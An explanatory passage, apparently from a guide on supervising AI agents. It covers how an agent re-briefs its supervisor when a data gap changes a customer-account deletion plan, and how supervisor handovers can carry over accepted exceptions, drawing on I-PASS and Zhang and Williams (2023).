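An agreed plan sometimes has to change during the work. Lindley and colleagues distinguish between telling the people who need to know about a change and building in checkpoints as ways to keep collaborators coordinated when it does. A re-briefing combines the two. The agent pauses, explains what has changed and why, and waits for the supervisor to accept or correct the revised plan before continuing.

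An agent need not report every change to its plan. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs about Plans* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) presents an algorithm for teams whose members have different beliefs about which plans will work. The agent tracks what it believes, what its teammates believe, and what they believe about one another. It can then adapt its own actions to their expectations or tell them something they don't know. Zhang and Williams evaluated the algorithm's success rate and how well it scaled to larger problems, but not whether people understand a changed plan.

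In the shop, the agent might find that the login table covers only the past 18 months. It can no longer tell whether someone last logged in 20 months ago. If it simply uses the data it has, it may delete customers whom the supervisor wants to keep, so it should re-brief her:

- What changed: logins from more than 18 months ago are missing.
- What this affects: the list in step 2 and the count in step 3.
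- What the agent proposes: keep every account whose last login it cannot establish.
- What happens to its authority: nothing, since it needs no new permissions.
- What would trigger another pause: the revised list contains fewer than 5,000 accounts.

The supervisor should then apply the new rule to a difficult case and compare her answer with the agent's, as she would before the original job. She also has to replace the old plan everywhere it is used. If the agent gets a reminder every five steps and nobody updates it, the reminder will steer the agent back to the old plan. An automated monitor that still uses the old plan will flag correct work.

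A change of supervisor creates the opposite problem, since the plan may stay the same while the person who understands it leaves. Suppose the first supervisor told the agent in a chat message not to delete the accounts of 200 customers with guarantees, but never added this to the plan. Her successor sees that the agent skipped 200 accounts on the list, mistakes this for a deviation, and tells the agent to delete them.

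A handover should therefore cover the exceptions the outgoing supervisor has accepted and her reasons, the current step, any irreversible actions, the open questions, and what to do if the next check fails. In I-PASS, a hospital handover method, the incoming person also summarizes the handover, which in this case might reveal that he thinks all the listed accounts should be removed. He should then ask the agent to describe the remaining work, because it may have received instructions that the first supervisor has forgotten.

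The agent should not delete anything while responsibility is passing between supervisors. The new supervisor also has to replace the previous one's name in the last column of the plan, or the next alarm will go to someone who has left. The evidence for the I-PASS handoff routine comes from doctors handing patients to other doctors, so it does not show how well such a routine works when an agent continues the job. Researchers could test this by leaving one accepted exception out of the written plan and counting how many incoming supervisors discover it before they order the agent to undo it.
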